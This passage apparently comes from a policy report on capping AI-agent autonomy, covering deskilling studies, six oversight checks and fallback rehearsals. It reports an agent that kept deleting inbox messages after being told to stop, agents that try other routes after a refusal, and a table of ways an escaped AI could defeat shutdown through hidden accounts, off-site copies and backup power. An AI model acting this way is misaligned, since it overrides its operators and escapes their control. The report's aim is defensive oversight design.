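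AI may not have caused the whole drop. The two groups of patients differed, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may just have been busier.

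A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar tool. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of examinations before they had the tool and in 30.0 percent after they gave it up, though six of the 13 found them less often than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, since those doctors were still using AI for other patients at the time.

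Even a temporary loss of skill matters for a fallback, because staff need the fallback on the first day without AI, before they can recover their skills. The Polish study is closer to this kind of sudden outage. But its doctors still got some practice without the tool, whereas a grid dispatcher who uses an AI agent on every shift would get none. Neither study can show how much a dispatcher or a caseworker would forget.

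AI can also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with an AI tool later did better on their own than those who trained without one. The study included only six doctors, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to test people's unaided skills regularly rather than assume that AI must erode them.

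A whole occupation can lose a skill if nobody new learns it. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, recalls that American states had to call programmers out of retirement in 2020 to keep unemployment benefits running, because the systems used COBOL, an old language that few young programmers learn. Price, of the research organisation RAND, proposes a reserve of people who keep up the skills that essential services need. They would have to practise on the current system. The retired programmers could help because the old software was still in use, but a retired caseworker may not know a system that the office has since rebuilt around an agent.

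### Six checks

An authority can test whether a limit holds by deliberately triggering it, as a fire inspector tests an alarm. The table gives a sign of success and a sign of failure for each check.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce limits in permissions | The payment system refuses a forbidden command from the agent's own account | Only the agent's instructions or a staff handbook forbid the command |
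| Cap rate and size | A test batch stops at the cap, even when several agents share the work | Each agent has a separate count, or an agent can change its own cap |
| Release in stages | The first stage catches a fault that testers put there on purpose | The next stage begins on a fixed date, whatever the results |
| Rehearse rollback and manual operation | An ordinary shift restores the earlier version and does the work by hand within the time the rating assumes | The exercise depends on one expert, or on a login that fails when the AI does |
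| Log and sample decisions | An auditor can trace a random decision through records the agent can't edit, and reviewers catch planted errors | The agent's own summary is the only record, or reviewers approve the planted errors |
| Set triggers for changing the level | The level changes on the day a trigger occurs | A manager can postpone the change until a busy period ends |

The first check takes priority because agents don't always follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends software that blocks a list of dangerous actions, allows a list of harmless ones, and sends everything else, including actions nobody anticipated, to a person.

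Permissions tend to grow because broad ones are convenient. Anthropic reports that many users had given Claude Code blanket permission to run commands, and its automatic mode removes the riskiest of these permissions. An office could make every temporary permission expire after a day, which would have ended the one granted for the engineer's weekend repair. Testers should also try several routes to the same forbidden result, because *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal.

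A good cap on an agent's daily changes depends on how fast people can notice and repair mistakes. Suppose an office takes five days to notice an error and its clerks can correct 50 records a day. If the agent may change 100 records a day, the worst case is 500 wrong records and ten days of repairs. If the office could tolerate only two days of repairs, the cap would have to be 20 records a day. Anthropic's automatic mode also limits failed attempts, so the agent has to stop and a person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

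Releasing an update in stages works only if the first stage is large enough. If an update misreads the income of one family in 1,000, a first stage of 500 families has about a 39 percent chance of including one of them. Raising the chance to 95 percent would take about 3,000 families. The first stage should also include people with irregular work or several jobs, since an update that works for a salaried teacher may fail for them.

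Rehearsals need to test volume as well as skill. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a day and its staff can decide 200 by hand. A ten-day outage leaves a backlog of 8,000. If the agent can handle 1,200 claims a day when it returns, clearing the backlog takes another 40 days. The office could plan to decide the most urgent claims first, or pay everyone provisionally. Some exercises should take place without the internet or the usual records. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* warns that the ability to question, pause or reverse an AI system depends on conditions like these, which can weaken quickly.

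Planted errors help to interpret the log. If caseworkers used to reject one in ten of the agent's suggestions and now reject one in 100, either the agent has improved or the caseworkers have stopped reading them. An auditor can tell which is more likely by mixing 20 wrong suggestions into a month's work, as long as these resemble the agent's real errors. The auditor has to remove any that the caseworkers miss before they affect a claimant.

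The triggers should make it easier to lower the level than to raise it. A serious incident or a new use of the agent's output should require a fresh rating, just as a new model or a wider permission does, and the authority should lower the level until that rating is done. Under this rule, the fraud team in the benefits office would have had to stop using the flags until somebody had rated that use. The authority should raise the level only after the function has passed every check and a named person has agreed.

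Lowering an agent's autonomy level can cause harm if nobody is ready to take over. A grid company that loses its agent during a storm may overload its dispatchers. Lowering the level is especially difficult after staff fail a manual exercise, because they aren't ready to do more. The company should then bring in trained help, practise in quiet hours, and let the agent keep its existing tasks under a smaller cap until the staff pass.

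### Whether withdrawal stays affordable

An office might pass all these checks and still become so dependent on an agent that it could not give it up. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that this could happen to American infrastructure. They argue that as AI replaces workers, people will have fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They want operators and governments to build in resilience now, before mistakes become too difficult and expensive to correct.

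They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they are still struggling with. They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI helps manage the power grid and its data centres need electricity, water and communications.

Pendleton and colleagues don't oppose adoption, and they think the current investment boom is strong enough to pay for making AI more resilient. Waiting can also do harm, for example if a better forecast would have prevented an outage. But their warning fits the earlier example of a city deciding whether to adopt an AI system it could later withdraw. In that example, a high cost of withdrawal cancelled the advantage of adopting early.

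An authority could track how hard it would be for each operator to stop relying on its AI agent by asking once a year how many people the operator would need to hire, how long training them would take, and how much it would have to pay to leave its contracts. Suppose a water company could return to manual scheduling in two weeks in the first year, two months in the second and eight months in the third. Even if its daily operations had gone well, an authority with a three-month limit would require the company to rebuild its staff before giving the agent more work.

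### Why cutting the power is not a reliable last resort

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. It describes six responses, from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Response | Why it might fail |
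|---|---|
| The developer or operator monitors the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| The developer or cloud provider disconnects it and cancels its logins | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| The developer shuts down the model | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| The data centre's operator shuts down the site | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
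| The government makes network companies cut the connection | Many companies have to act, and one missed route is enough |
| The utility or government cuts the electricity | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Backup power is a practical obstacle, since it kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Officials might also struggle to find the right building, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one and can be done at smaller, less visible sites.

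Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify, and assume the system can't quickly move elsewhere. If it could, cutting the power would be even less likely to work. In an extreme emergency, though, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. The paper covers only the United States.

Most operators should be able to cut the agent off at their own end. A power company doesn't have to shut down a data centre in another state if its own switches can reject the agent's commands. The company could test this by cancelling the agent's access during a quiet hour and checking whether any of its commands still get through. It should repeat the test with the supplier's staff unavailable. Cancelling access works only if the company knows every account the agent can use, so an agent that has secretly created new ones could get around it.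 Equipment that accepts commands only from a short approved list would give some protection even then.

### Whether resilience can replace limits

Some researchers would put more effort into helping society withstand failures, whatever their source. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of defences against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they consider it unwise to rely only on aligning models or restricting access to them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already contrasted adaptation with the usual focus on controlling dangerous capabilities.

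Resilience no longer lacks funding pledges. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But a large pledge is little evidence that a particular water company can run its pumps by hand.

Unlike limits on autonomy, resilience also works against agents the operator doesn't control. A utility can't restrict an attacker's agent, but manual controls and spare parts help whether a fault comes from the utility's own agent, an intruder or a storm. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, warns that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses in industrial equipment, and calls for making resilience a central aim of American policy on AI security.

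Resilience helps people much less when a court has wrongly jailed them or an election office has wrongly removed them from the register. The institution may recover while the person's loss remains. Prevention matters more than recovery for such harms, so resilience can't replace the limits.

Kapoor and colleagues don't propose replacing them either. They favour a broad mix of defences and accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They object to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. That is a fair criticism of a limit that nobody reviews, and a good reason to have triggers that can raise an agent's level of autonomy as well as lower it.

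Caution can also come from users themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that safety concerns have slowed the spread of AI in high-stakes work. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals had adopted the tool before its failures became clear, so an authority shouldn't rely on users' caution alone.

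Resilience and limits also depend on each other. An authority can't credibly threaten to suspend an agent if the service would collapse without it, and staff keep their manual skills only if they still do some of the work. A working fallback can also justify a higher level of autonomy, because it reduces the harm from a failure. A water company could reasonably let an agent schedule its pumps at level 4 if staff can take over by hand within an hour, but not if it has dismissed its schedulers.
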